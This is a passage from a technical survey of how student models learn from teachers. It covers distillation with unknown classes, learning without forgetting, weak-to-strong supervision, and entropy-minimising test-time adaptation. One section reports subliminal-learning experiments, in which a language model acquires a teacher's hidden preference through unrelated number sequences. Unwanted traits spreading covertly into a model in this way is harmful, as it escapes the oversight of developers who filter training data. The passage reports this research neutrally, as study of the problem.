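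Another option is to give the unknown images a label of their own. Allabadi, Lucic and colleagues do this for systems that locate objects in photographs (*Generalized Open-World Semi-Supervised Object Detection*, 2023). They train a separate autoencoder (a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it) on each known class. An object counts as unknown if none of the autoencoders can reconstruct it well. Where this conflicts with the teacher's pseudo-label, they use the "unknown" label. They then train a new student from scratch on the known classes and "unknown".

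The gain for the known classes was negligible. Their average precision was between 64.3% and 64.7% whether the student made no allowance for unknown objects, filtered them out or learned them as a class. Average precision for the unknown class was only about 10%. Much of the difficulty was in locating the objects, since an idealised version with better locations reached 36.8%.

### Learning from a fixed teacher

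Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge Distillation Meets Open-Set Semi-Supervised Learning*, train a separate teacher on the labelled images and then freeze it, instead of letting the network label images for itself. The student learns from the true labels where they exist, and from the teacher on all images, including those of unknown classes.

Their method, semantic representational distillation (SRD), has the teacher's classifier judge the student's features. Let x_T and x_S be the features that teacher and student compute for the same image. A small extra network φ converts the student's features to the teacher's format, and the teacher's final layer, with weights W, turns both into logits. The loss is the squared distance between the two sets of logits:

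‖Wᵀx_T − Wᵀφ(x_S)‖² = ‖Wᵀ(x_T − φ(x_S))‖²

A difference in features therefore adds to this loss only to the extent that it changes the teacher's logits. Suppose the teacher has three features, its dog logit equals the first, its cat logit equals the second, and the third affects neither. If the student's features differ from the teacher's by 0.5, 0 and 4, the loss is only 0.25. A second, weaker term compares the features directly, so the student is still trained to match the third feature.

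Yang and colleagues justify keeping the unknown classes with the linear algebra idea of a basis, a set of vectors whose combinations produce every other vector in a space. They suggest that the known classes together can serve as an approximate basis for describing unknown ones. A goldfish and a flatfish both have fins and eyes, so a teacher trained on one can partly describe the other. Similarly, logits of 3 for dog and 1 for cat describe a fox as having many dog features and some cat features. The student learns this description, and the features behind it may help it recognise cats and dogs.

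This is an analogy, not a theorem. With two known classes, a description has only two numbers, so a fox and an odd-looking dog can have the same description. The 100 known classes in the experiments allow much finer descriptions.

The labelled data were all of CIFAR-100, and the unlabelled data were 100,000 images from TinyImageNet, with only about 10% of the classes in common. The table gives the percentage accuracy of three small networks on CIFAR-100. In the filtered rows, a detector trained alongside the student removed images suspected of belonging to unknown classes.

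| Training | ResNet8×4 | WRN40-1 | ShuffleNetV1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 72.5 | 72.0 | 70.6 |
| Own pseudo-labels, no threshold | 33.3 | 54.5 | 42.5 |
| FixMatch | 68.9 | 65.5 | 61.3 |
| OpenMatch | 70.4 | 69.1 | 66.9 |
| MixMatch | 74.3 | 74.0 | 75.8 |
| Ordinary distillation, labelled images only | 73.3 | 73.5 | 74.1 |
| Ordinary distillation, all images | 74.7 | 75.1 | 76.5 |
| Ordinary distillation, filtered | 74.6 | 75.3 | 76.5 |
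| SRD, labelled images only | 75.9 | 74.8 | 76.4 |
| SRD, all images | 76.2 | 75.3 | 77.4 |
| SRD, filtered | 76.1 | 75.5 | 77.4 |

Filtering out the unknown classes changed the distilled students' accuracy by less than a quarter of a point in either direction, so these classes did no measurable harm. The unlabelled images added 1.4 to 2.5 points to ordinary distillation but only 0.3 to 1.0 to SRD, which got most of its advantage from the labelled images. Replacing TinyImageNet with 1.8 million photographs of places, which are less like the known classes, barely changed SRD's accuracy.

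OpenMatch did worse than training on labels alone, even though its detectors rejected most of the unknown images most of the time. But the comparison favours distillation. The distilled students learned from larger teachers that were 76% to 79% accurate, while the semi-supervised methods had no such teachers. Those methods were also designed for a shortage of labels, and here every CIFAR-100 training image was labelled. MixMatch, which trains on predictions averaged over several altered copies of each image, improved all three networks without a teacher or a filter.

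### Why freezing the teacher matters

The network that trained on its own pseudo-labels without a threshold gave about 90% of the unlabelled images the same wrong label, "crocodile", and then classified about half of the test images as crocodiles too. A feedback loop probably explains this. If slightly too many unknown images get the label "crocodile", training raises the bias of that output. More images then get the label in the next round, eventually including images of known classes.

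A frozen teacher cannot take part in such a loop. It may classify a fox as a dog, but it will not classify more animals as dogs when the student learns this error. With soft labels, the gradient also falls to zero once the student's prediction matches the teacher's, whereas a pseudo-label keeps pushing the predicted probability towards 1.

Another distillation method that Yang and colleagues tested helps to separate these two effects. It needs a class for every image, so they used the frozen teacher's top class as a pseudo-label. Adding the unlabelled images lowered accuracy by 1.7 and 0.6 points for two of the networks and raised it by 1.6 points for the third. Even the largest drop was far smaller than the collapse to 33%. This suggests that freezing the teacher prevents the collapse and that soft labels reduce the remaining harm.

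Freezing the teacher does not make its answers on unknown classes reliable. Yang and colleagues found that the frozen teacher changed its top class for about 40% of the unlabelled images when they altered the images slightly. An extra loss that made the student match the teacher across different crops lowered accuracy in every case, presumably because the targets contradicted one another. Some methods that copy the teacher's internal features also did worse with the unlabelled images than without them. All these figures are accuracies on known classes, so they don't measure how confidently the students would label an unknown class such as a fox.

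### Accuracy can hide the damage

Chen and colleagues looked for signs of trouble that accuracy on known classes does not reveal. The most sensitive was class concentration, which can be calculated without true labels. It is the KL divergence of the network's average prediction over the unlabelled images from a uniform distribution, and equals log K − H, where K is the number of classes and H is the entropy of that average prediction. It is zero if the network uses all classes equally and log K if it gives every image the same label, which the "crocodile" network nearly did.

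When house numbers made up half the pool, FixMatch's concentration rose from 0.14 to 0.55, while its accuracy fell by less than a point. This may be less harmful than the hidden deterioration Chen and colleagues take it to be. Suppose the network still spreads the CIFAR-10 half of the pool evenly over the ten classes but gives every house number the same label. One class then has an average probability of 0.55 and the others have 0.05 each, for a concentration of 0.63. The measured 0.55 could therefore mean that the network was assigning the house numbers to one or two classes while still handling the known images properly.

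The measure also responded least to the most harmful images. Adding CIFAR-100 lowered FixMatch's accuracy by almost nine points but raised concentration only to 0.23, probably because such varied objects resemble many different classes. The average entropy of the predictions rose from 0.43 to 0.69 with CIFAR-100, but fell to 0.15 when house numbers made up 20% of the pool. A developer who watches for rising entropy could therefore notice the CIFAR-100 images but miss the house numbers.

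Chen and colleagues also estimated how often images from outside CIFAR-10 passed the confidence threshold. For FixMatch with CIFAR-100, the rate was about 2% of the rate for known-class images. This is hard to reconcile with the nine-point loss, or with the fact that nearly all the vehicles passed SSB's threshold. For another method, the ratio was close to 3% whether the added images were objects, digits or pure noise, so the estimate may not measure what it is meant to.

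Wrong labels can make a network's uncertainty estimates less reliable even when every training image belongs to a known class. *When Accuracy Is Not Enough* (Mao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied methods that try to find and correct errors while training on data with many wrong labels. Researchers usually judge these methods by accuracy alone, but Mao and colleagues froze the trained networks and measured how well the energy score detected unknown inputs. The table shows results in per cent for six methods on CIFAR-100 at a noise rate of 50%.

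| Method | Accuracy | Near OOD AUROC | Far OOD AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProMix | 79.3 | 76.1 | 63.9 |
| UNICON | 77.6 | 75.7 | 76.1 |
| PSSCL | 77.0 | 77.4 | 73.2 |
| DivideMix | 75.6 | 76.8 | 60.4 |
| LongReMix | 75.5 | 76.2 | 72.5 |
| RRL | 74.6 | 47.8 | 56.6 |

The accuracies differ by at most five points, but the far OOD AUROCs differ by almost 20. ProMix was the most accurate method but ranked fourth on far OOD inputs. On near OOD inputs, five of the methods performed almost equally well, and RRL was slightly worse than guessing. On CIFAR-10 with the same noise rate, RRL was 93.9% accurate, but its AUROCs were 48.3% and 51.1%.

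Mao and colleagues call the underlying problem uncertainty collapse. Known-class images that the network misclassifies, mostly with low confidence, get the same scores as unknown inputs. Switching from correct to noisy labels lowered DivideMix's AUROC for separating these two groups from about 71% to about 50%, even though the network made fewer errors.

This overlap is less serious for a teacher than it sounds, because a filter should reject both foxes and misclassified cats. It is a bigger problem when unknown inputs score as high as correctly classified ones, which must often have happened with RRL.

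The evidence comes from single training runs and is less consistent when label errors occur naturally. On Food-101N, a set of food photographs with labels from the web, RRL was the most accurate method and had the best AUROC, at 97.7%. Across all the tests, the correlation between accuracy and AUROC was about 0.71, so a more accurate network was still usually the better detector.

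## What a student can learn where its teacher lacks knowledge

In the tests on unlabelled photographs, the frozen teachers were unreliable on unknown classes, but their students still improved on the known ones. A student can also learn what its teacher does not know, but only from another source, such as true labels for the new classes or the student's own earlier training. According to *Beyond Dark Knowledge* (2026), most distillation research assumes that teachers label inputs that resemble their training data, and whether their predictions stay well calibrated on other inputs is largely an open question.

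### Learning new classes without forgetting the old ones

Suppose the owner of the cat-and-dog classifier wants it to recognise foxes and wolves too, but no longer has the photographs of cats and dogs. Training on the new photographs changes the features that the old outputs depend on, so accuracy on cats and dogs falls. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Li and Hoiem (2016), in *Learning without Forgetting*, limit it by using the old network as a teacher:

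1. Run the old network on every new photograph and record its probabilities for the old classes.
2. Add outputs with random weights for the new classes, and train only those outputs until they settle.
3. Train the whole network on the new photographs, with true labels as targets for the new outputs and the recorded probabilities as targets for the old ones.

Apart from a standard penalty on large weights, the loss for one image is

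loss = −log p_new − λ Σ_i q_i log p_i

where p_new is the probability of the correct new class. The sum runs over the old classes, and q_i and p_i are the recorded and current probabilities at a temperature of 2. The weight λ is 1 in most of the experiments.

If the old network gave a fox 0.88 for dog and 0.12 for cat, the old outputs get targets of 0.73 and 0.27 at this temperature, while the new outputs get a target of 1 for fox. The targets do not conflict, because the old and new classes have separate softmax functions. The 0.73 represents the old network's response to the picture, so it does not matter that the picture shows no dog. Keeping that response stable should also keep the response to real dogs stable, as long as dogs and foxes activate many of the same features.

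Li and Hoiem started from networks trained on ImageNet or on the scenes in Places365. The table shows accuracy in per cent, except for the new-task figures on VOC, a set of common objects, which are mean average precision. Fine-tuning does not use the recorded probabilities, and joint training also uses the old data.

| Old task, then new task | Old task: original network | Old: fine-tuning | Old: Learning without Forgetting | Old: joint training | New: fine-tuning | New: Learning without Forgetting |
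|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, then VOC objects | 57.0 | 55.3 | 56.2 | 56.9 | 75.8 | 76.1 |
| ImageNet, then bird species | 57.0 | 50.9 | 54.7 | 55.3 | 57.0 | 57.7 |
| Places365, then bird species | 51.7 | 43.3 | 47.9 | 50.2 | 35.8 | 34.8 |
| ImageNet, then MNIST digits | 57.1 | 47.0 | 49.8 | 57.0 | 99.3 | 99.3 |

The recorded probabilities prevented slightly more than half of the forgetting in the first three rows, but only about a quarter of it with digits. Li and Hoiem expected this failure, since pen strokes contain little information about how a network tells animals apart. Joint training caused almost no forgetting, so the network had the capacity for both tasks and the digits were poor substitutes for the old photographs. The digits are also the only new classes in the table completely unrelated to the old task. ImageNet already contains narrower versions of the VOC classes,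 so the old network had already learned a good deal about them.

With a larger network, VGG, learning birds after ImageNet lowered accuracy on the old task by 8.2 points, compared with 0.2 points for joint training. Li and Hoiem also applied step 2 to fine-tuning, which improved its results in the table. Without step 2, accuracy on ImageNet after learning birds fell to 42.5% with fine-tuning and 53.5% with the recorded probabilities.

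### When the old network misleads

Each task in these tests had its own outputs, so the network never had to choose between an old class and a new one. In a test with a single list of 80 old and 20 new classes, *Maintaining Discrimination and Fairness in Class Incremental Learning* (2019) found that distillation left the network more inclined to mistake old classes for new ones. The distillation loss compares only the old outputs. Suppose the old network gives an image of a dog logits of 3 for dog and 1 for cat, and the new network gives it the same two logits plus 5 for fox. The distillation loss is at its minimum because the old outputs match, but the new network assigns "fox" a probability of 0.87.

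The old network's features can also be unsuitable for new images. Many image networks contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale features using averages and variances from the training data. *Adapt Your Teacher* (2023) points out that these statistics no longer fit when the data change. The student then adjusts its weights to compensate, which needlessly overwrites old knowledge. The paper proposes updating the statistics of both networks on the new data.

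*Bridge Past and Future* (2024) examined the candidate regions in which an old object detector taught a new one. These regions captured 70.5% of the objects from old classes and 58.6% of those from new classes, so distillation often copied the old detector's response to objects it could not name. The method therefore uses a second model as the main teacher in regions with new objects. *Mitigating Background Shift in Class-Incremental Semantic Segmentation* (2024), which deals with labelling every part of an image, weights distillation by the reliability of the old model's predictions. *HSI Image Enhancement Classification Based on Knowledge Distillation* (2026) masks some classes during distillation for a similar reason.

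These methods filter out the old network's response to a new class as an error, whereas Li and Hoiem treat it as a useful record. The images may explain the difference. A street scene with a new class of vehicle may also contain people and cars from the old classes, so a detector can still learn from the rest of the picture. If each photograph shows only a fox, filtering out the response to the fox leaves nothing to distil. *Adversarial Pseudo-replay for Exemplar-free Class-incremental Learning* (2025) keeps the new photographs but also distils on artificial substitutes for the old data, which could help when the new classes are as unrelated to the old ones as digits are to animals.

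### A stronger student with a weaker teacher

In Learning without Forgetting, the true labels supply what the old network lacks. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied students that had no true labels but had learned much more than their teachers beforehand. Their aim was to find out whether people could one day supervise models more capable than themselves, with a small model standing in for the people. The experiment has three steps:

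1. Train a small pretrained language model on true labels, then have it label new examples.
2. Train a much larger pretrained model on those labels.
3. Train another copy of the larger model on true labels, to estimate the best result it could reach.

The measure of success is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student's accuracy − weak teacher's accuracy) / (best accuracy − weak teacher's accuracy)

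If the teacher is 60% accurate, the student 75%, and the larger model trained on true labels 90%, the PGR is 0.5. A student that matches its teacher scores 0, and one that does worse scores below 0.

On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when its teacher was a GPT-2-level model. Results were much worse for predicting which chatbot responses people prefer. Burns and colleagues suggest that the weak labels show the student which task to perform, while its ability to perform the task comes mainly from pretraining.

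Adding a loss that encourages confident predictions raised the recovered share on language tasks to nearly 80%. In a simple version, the target mixes the weak label with the student's own top answer. Suppose the weak teacher gives a film review a 0.7 probability of being positive, while the student gives it 0.2. Training on the weak label pulls the student towards 0.7 and changes its answer. If the target instead averages 0.7 with the student's own answer of "negative", counted as 0, it becomes 0.35 and the answer stays negative. This helps only if the student is right more often than the teacher when they disagree, because it also preserves the student's wrong answers.

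These experiments test a teacher that makes mistakes, not one that has never seen a class. Burns and colleagues made each of their 22 language datasets a two-class task and trained the weak model on true labels for both classes. They also caution that the student's pretraining text contained examples of people doing such tasks well, which may make its abilities unusually easy to draw out. Even if a student had learned the difference between foxes and dogs in pretraining, a teacher that labels every fox "dog" would not train it to separate them.

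### Inputs that the teacher leaves unlabelled

A teacher can also decline to label some inputs. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) explain in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* how the student may still learn to classify them, an effect they call coverage expansion. In their example, the teacher labels a review positive if it contains "incredible" and negative if it contains "horrible", and leaves all other reviews unlabelled. A student that only counts words can reproduce these rules exactly and learn nothing else, but one that starts from a pretrained representation of whole sentences can extend the labels to reviews with similar meanings.

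An earlier theory put the student's error in this example at no more than

P(S) × 4α(1 − α) + P(T)

where S is the set of labelled inputs, T is the set of unlabelled ones, and α is the teacher's error rate on S. If the rules label 60% of reviews with an error rate of 10%, this limit is 0.6 × 0.36 + 0.4, or about 62%, which is worse than guessing. The formula counts every unlabelled review as an error, so it can't account for coverage expansion.

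Lang and colleagues assume that within each true class, the teacher labels more than half of the covered inputs correctly. They also rely on two further conditions. The student must usually give neighbouring inputs, such as paraphrases of one review, the same answer. The third condition, expansion, requires the unlabelled inputs to have enough correctly labelled neighbours. Let B be the unlabelled inputs of one class and A the correctly labelled ones. For any part U of B that makes up more than a share q of it,

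P(N(U) | A) > c × P(U | B)

where N(U) contains all the neighbours of U. If c is 0.5, any tenth of the unlabelled dogs must have neighbours among more than a twentieth of the correctly labelled dogs, provided that q is below a tenth.

Let U be the unlabelled dogs that the student misclassifies. If the student always gives neighbours the same answer, it must also misclassify the correctly labelled neighbours of U, which means disagreeing with the labels it trained on. If it disagrees on 2% of the correctly labelled dogs and c is 0.5, then U is less than 4% of the unlabelled dogs, or at most q if q is larger. So a student that fits the correct labels well cannot make many mistakes on the unlabelled inputs. Lang and colleagues extend the result to students that are consistent only on average, and show how to check the expansion condition on a finite sample.

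Foxes violate the first assumption, because a cat-and-dog teacher is wrong about every fox it labels. If the teacher rejects all the foxes instead, the student has no photographs labelled "fox" to generalise from. Most of a fox's neighbours may then be labelled "dog", and the student would extend that label to the fox, as it does with other unlabelled photographs. Rejection therefore keeps false labels out of the transfer set but doesn't teach the student to reject foxes. New breeds are more promising, because if the teacher has never seen huskies and leaves them unlabelled, the student can still learn from other breeds that huskies are dogs.

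### Supervisors outside their training data

A stronger student may even do worse than its teacher when the inputs are unfamiliar to the teacher. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) trained weak models on ordinary ImageNet photographs and used them to label the corrupted photographs in ImageNet-C. The strong student was less accurate than its weak teacher on 11 of the 19 types of corruption.

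Corruption is a covariate shift that adds no new classes, so the teacher can still choose the right label. The result therefore does not measure the harm from unknown classes, which may be greater.

One of their tests on language models comes closer to the case where the teacher lacks knowledge. The weak model learned from people's judgements of which responses were more helpful, then had to choose the more harmless response in new pairs. Its training did not cover harmlessness, although the task was still to choose between two responses.

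Jeon and colleagues propose RAVEN, which trains the student on a weighted average of several weak models' answers and learns the weights along with the student. Training starts with examples on which all the weak models agree. In their experiments, RAVEN improved on the best alternatives by 33% to 57%, depending on the type of task, and usually gave the most accurate weak model the largest weight. Like the weights for federated clients, these weights cannot help the student recognize foxes if no teacher can. If every teacher labeled a fox as a dog, the student would even train on that error from the start.

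Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, show why it is hard to choose supervisors without true labels. They study linear students that predict numbers, and measure mean squared error. In one of their examples, u, z and v are independent quantities, each equally likely to be 1 or −1. A supervisor predicts 2u + z + v. The student can represent u and z but not v, so it learns 2u + z. Whether this helps depends on the true target:

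| True target | Supervisor's error | Student's error |
|---|---|---|
| u/2 + v | 3.25 | 4.25 |
| −u/2 − v | 11.25 | 8.25 |

Dropping v hurts the student in the first row, where v is the part the supervisor got right, and helps in the second, where v is part of the mistake. The inputs and the supervisor's predictions are identical in both rows, so telling the two cases apart requires some true labels, however much unlabelled data is available.

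Li and Cai also prove that disagreements among supervisors cannot reveal an error that all the supervisors share. Their results do not cover missing classes, but a shared mistake about foxes would be a natural example of such an error.

Close imitation also passes on a teacher's poor confidence estimates. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove that the calibration errors of student and teacher differ by at most

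2 √(1 − exp(−d))

where d is the average KL divergence of the student's predictions from the teacher's. Their measure of calibration error runs from 0 to 2. If d is 0.01, the two errors differ by at most 0.2, so a teacher with an error of 0.6 cannot have a student with an error below 0.4. A student can therefore become much better calibrated only by departing from its teacher. The proof assumes that every class has a probability above zero, which rules out a teacher with no fox output.

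### Learning digits from noise

A student can also gain from inputs that belong to no class at all. Cloud and colleagues showed this in 2025 in an experiment on what they call subliminal learning. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, repeated it 100 times with different random seeds:

1. Create a network with ten outputs for the MNIST digits and three extra outputs that stand for nothing. Use the same random initial weights for the teacher and the student.
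2. Train the teacher on real digits, using only its ten digit outputs.
3. Train the student on 60,000 images of random noise to match the teacher's probabilities over the three extra outputs.
4. Test the student on real digits, using its ten digit outputs.

The student never saw a digit, a label or any of the teacher's digit outputs. Its accuracy still averaged 55.3%, compared with 10% for guessing, and ranged from 26% to 76% across runs.

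The extra outputs carry information about digits because all 13 outputs use the same hidden features. The teacher's training changed those features, which also changed its extra outputs. The student has to change its own features to match those outputs.

The effect of one small training step shows why this change can be useful. Let Δ be the difference between the teacher's trained weights and the shared initial weights. Let J be the matrix of slopes that describes how the extra outputs on a noise image respond to each weight. If Δ is small, the gap between the teacher's and the student's extra outputs is about JΔ. A step that reduces the squared gap moves the student's weights by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is the step size. The dot product of this movement with the teacher's own movement is

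Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η ‖JΔ‖²

which is never negative. Suppose there are two weights, the teacher's training changed them by (2, 1), and the slopes of a single extra output are (1, −1). The gap is 1, so the student's weights move by η(1, −1). The second weight moves the wrong way, but the dot product with (2, 1) is still η. If the teacher itself took only one small step to reduce its digit errors, the student's step reduces them too or leaves them unchanged.

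The guarantee covers only one step, and it requires shared initial weights because otherwise the gap also reflects the different starting points. Kitkana and Arora found that, over a full training run, the student's updates pointed slightly towards lower digit error in 78% of steps. The average cosine between the updates and the direction of lower digit error was only 0.0075, so the effect came from a very weak tendency that accumulated over many steps.

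They then removed that tendency. Let g be the gradient for matching the extra outputs and t the gradient for classifying digits. Whenever the two pointed partly the same way, they replaced g with

g − (g · t / ‖t‖²) t

This subtracts the part of g that would help with digits. The student matched the extra outputs about as well as before, but its accuracy on digits fell to 10.1%. The result is strong evidence that the shared direction caused the learning. The subtraction has limited use as a defence against unwanted traits, because computing t requires labelled examples of the traits one wants to keep out.

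### What the noise images transmit

Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, explain the same effect through the student's digit logits. For one step by the teacher on one digit image and one step by the student on one noise image, they derive

change in digit logits ≈ −η η_T M Mᵀ ∇ℓ

where η and η_T are the two step sizes and ∇ℓ is the slope of the teacher's digit loss with respect to its digit logits. The matrix M describes how a change made for the extra outputs on the noise image affects the digit outputs on the digit image. Multiplying M by its own transpose ensures that the change never increases the digit loss, to a first approximation. Longer training adds other terms, and they argue that these mostly average out while the useful part accumulates.

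Their experiments used a network with one hidden layer:

| Condition | Accuracy on digits (%) |
|---|---|
| Same initial weights | 75.16 |
| Different initial weights | 9.52 |
| Same initial weights, only the shared layers train | 73.11 |
| Same initial weights, only the extra outputs train | 8.37 |

Accuracy rose steeply as the number of extra outputs increased from one to about ten, then levelled off, and the best students reached around 83%. Noise images transferred more than real digits. Li, Ying and colleagues attribute this to noise activating a wider range of the network's features, whereas digits occupy a narrow part of the input space.

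Shared initial weights are not enough if the teacher moves too far from them. Chauhan and Shah (2026), in *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment*, varied the teacher's learning rate:

| Teacher's learning rate | Teacher's accuracy (%) | Student's accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0003 | 94.3 | 54.3 |
| 0.003 | 96.6 | 27.5 |
| 0.01 | 94.8 | 10.4 |

The teacher in the last row classified digits as well as the one in the first, and Chauhan and Shah estimate that its extra outputs contained almost as much information about the digits (1.79 bits, compared with 1.84). But the student could no longer use that information because the teacher's features had changed too much. Averaging several teachers with different initial weights also eliminated the effect.

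In all these experiments, including the omitted-digit one, the teacher had already learned to recognize all the digits. The noise images gave the student no knowledge that the teacher lacked, and nothing in the results suggests that a teacher's class labels for noise are meaningful. By the same mechanism, a student trained on a cat-and-dog teacher's outputs for fox photographs could get better at recognizing cats and dogs if the two models started from nearly the same weights, but it could not learn from those outputs which animals are foxes.

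The mechanism also limits how much filtering can help. Removing every fox image from the transfer set removes the wrong labels the teacher gave them, but a student that started from the same weights as the teacher could still learn the teacher's other behaviors from the remaining images.

Similar effects occur in language models. Li, Ying and colleagues instructed a copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to prefer cats and had it write sequences of numbers. A second copy, trained on those sequences, named the cat as its favourite animal in 91.1% of responses, compared with 3.1% before training and 2.9% for a copy trained on numbers from a teacher without the preference. When the teacher answered medical questions instead of continuing number sequences, the student named the cat in 34.3% of responses.

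Transfer between language models may not always require identical starting points. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes transfer as most consistent between models derived from the same model, but cites recent work that found transfer between different models when the questions covered a broad range of subjects. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect in language models to LoRA, a method that trains small added matrices instead of the full weights. This explanation cannot account for the digit experiments, which did not use LoRA.

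## Models that adapt by lowering the entropy of their own predictions

In test-time adaptation, the teacher and the student are the same model, whereas in the digit experiments they only started from the same weights. A classifier already in use receives inputs that look different from its training data, such as photographs taken in snow, and updates itself on them without labels. It learns only from its own predictions, so a mistake on an unknown class can immediately become a training target.

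### Tent

The best-known method is Tent, which Dequan Wang, Evan Shelhamer and colleagues published in 2021. In its usual form it changes only the batch normalisation layers, which turn a feature value v into

γ × (v − μ) / σ + β

where μ and σ are the feature's mean and standard deviation, normally taken from the training data, and γ and β are learned constants. Tent handles each batch of inputs as follows:

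1. Compute μ and σ from the batch itself.
2. Predict a class for every input.
3. Adjust γ and β by one gradient step that lowers the average entropy of those predictions, and keep the new values for the next batch.

*COME* (Zhang, Bian et al., 2024) traces the idea to the observation that models tend to be more accurate when they are more confident. Tent raises a model's confidence to try to make it more accurate.

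### What one step does to a prediction

The effect on a single input follows from the slope of the entropy, H = −Σ p_i log p_i, with respect to each logit. Raising logit z_k changes probability p_i by p_i(1 − p_k) if i = k and by −p_i p_k otherwise. Substituting these into the derivative of H gives

∂H/∂z_k = −p_k (log p_k + H)

A step of size η that lowers entropy moves against this slope, so it changes the logit by η p_k (log p_k + H). For probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, H is 1.03, and a step of size 1 has these effects:

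| Class | Probability | log p + H | Change in logit | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.34 | +0.17 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.30 | −0.17 | −0.05 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.20 | −0.58 | −0.12 | 0.17 |

The formula doesn't use the true class. H is the average of −log p_i, so it is at least as large as −log p for the top class. The top logit therefore rises more than any other unless several classes tie for the top. The step helps if the input belongs to the top class and reinforces an error if it belongs to another known class. If the input belongs to a class the model has never seen, the model becomes more confident in an answer that cannot be right.

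With two classes, the change in the top logit is η p(1 − p) log[p/(1 − p)], where p is the top probability. The change is zero for a blurred pet at p = 0.5, 0.05η for a clear dog at 0.99, and 0.21η for the fox at 0.88, close to the maximum of 0.22η. Tent therefore changes the top logit most when the model is fairly sure but not certain, and many unknown inputs fall in that range.

The calculation assumes that each input's logits can change independently. In practice, all inputs in a batch share the same γ and β, so the gradients from the other inputs can outweigh the gradient from one fox.

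### Corrupted CIFAR-100 with unknown classes

Gao, Zhang and Liu (2024), in *Unified Entropy Optimization for Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation*, measured the harm on CIFAR-100-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption to the CIFAR-100 test images. They used the most severe level and ran through the corruptions in sequence without resetting the model. The unknown inputs, which made up half of each batch, were images of house numbers with the same corruption. They used the energy score to measure how familiar each input was. The figures are percentages, and UniEnt and UniEnt+ are the remedies they propose.

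| Method | Accuracy on known classes | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 53.3 | 60.6 | 95.0 |
| New μ and σ only | 57.2 | 72.5 | 84.3 |
| Tent | 54.7 | 65.0 | 94.8 |
| Tent with a confidence filter | 60.0 | 75.4 | 82.8 |
| Tent with UniEnt | 59.1 | 89.3 | 51.1 |
| Tent with UniEnt+ | 58.6 | 91.4 | 41.1 |

In an earlier study of the same kind, *Towards Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation Utilizing the Wisdom of Crowds in Entropy Minimization*, Lee, Das and colleagues (2023) found that Tent's accuracy fell from 64.0% on CIFAR-100-C alone to 54.7% once the house numbers were added. Gao and colleagues report that adapting on such a mixture also makes a model worse at detecting unknown classes.

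They give two causes. The first is that unknown inputs distort the normalisation statistics. Suppose a feature averages 10 for pets and 6 for foxes, with a standard deviation of 2 in each group. In a batch of pets, a typical pet is normalised to 0. If half the batch is foxes, the mean is 8 and the standard deviation 2.83, so the same pet is normalised to 0.71, and later layers receive a value that normally indicates something unusual. The second cause, derived above, is that lowering entropy on unknown inputs makes the model confident about them.

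Comparing Tent with the method that only updates the statistics helps separate the effect of distorted statistics from that of the entropy step. In Lee and colleagues' tests, adding the house numbers lowered accuracy by 3.4 points for the statistics-only method and 9.2 points for Tent, so distorted statistics seem to explain about a third of Tent's loss. Tent differs from the statistics-only method only in the entropy step, and its detection AUROC is 7.5 points lower.

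Unknown inputs do less harm when there are fewer of them, but they still do some. With one house-number image for every five known images, Tent scored lower than using the new statistics alone on a measure that combines classification with rejection (47.7 against 49.9). Gao and colleagues found that Tent also got worse over time. After ten passes through the corruptions, its accuracy had fallen to 37.5% and its AUROC to 53.7%, which is close to guessing.

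### Dropping inputs whose confidence falls

The filter in the table is the remedy that Lee and colleagues proposed. It relies on the fact that inputs in a batch can outvote one another:

1. Keep a copy of the original model and find the class c that it ranks first for an input.
2. Compare the probability of c in the adapted model with its probability in the original.
3. Lower the entropy only if that probability has stayed the same or risen. Otherwise leave the input out of the loss.

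If the original model gave an image of a fox a probability of 0.88 for dog and the adapted model gives it 0.80, the filter drops the image. Entropy minimisation should have raised that probability, so updates from other images must have lowered it. Lee and colleagues compared the gradients of images with the same predicted class and found that they pointed in similar directions for correctly classified images but not for misclassified ones. After long adaptation on CIFAR-10-C, the change in confidence separated correct from incorrect predictions with an AUROC of 89.4%, compared with 58.3% for the confidence itself.

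After 50 passes with house numbers in the data, the filter cut Tent's error on CIFAR-100-C from 85.2% to 42.6%. This prevented a collapse, but recomputing μ and σ without any entropy step gave 42.7%, so by then the entropy step was contributing almost nothing. The filter does not always prevent a collapse, since another adaptation method, SWR, still had an error of 72.6% on CIFAR-10-C with the filter.

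The two models also start with the same weights, so the filter can tell little from comparing them at first. It leaves the dropped inputs in the batch statistics and does not teach the model to reject them, which may be why the AUROC in the table is only 3 points higher than with the new statistics alone. If a fox resembled the dogs closely enough, adapting to the dogs would raise the model's confidence on the fox instead of lowering it.

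### Raising entropy on likely unknown inputs

UniEnt uses the suspected unknown inputs instead of dropping them. It sorts each batch by the direction of the features in a frozen copy of the original model:

1. Measure the cosine of the angle between an input's features and the final-layer weights of each class, and keep the largest value.
2. Rescale these values across the batch to run from 0 to 1, and fit a mixture of two bell curves to them.
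3. Let π be the probability that an input belongs to the curve with the higher mean. Treat it as known if π is at least 0.5, and as unknown otherwise.
4. Lower the entropy of the likely known inputs and raise that of the likely unknown ones.

A further term raises the entropy of the average prediction over the batch, which stops the model from giving every input the same label.

UniEnt+ replaces the sharp division with weights. It minimises the average of [π − λ(1 − π)] × H, where λ sets the strength of the push towards higher entropy. The CIFAR-100-C figures in the table are for λ = 0.2, which makes the bracket negative only when π is below one-sixth. The model therefore still becomes more confident about an input that is equally likely to be known or unknown.

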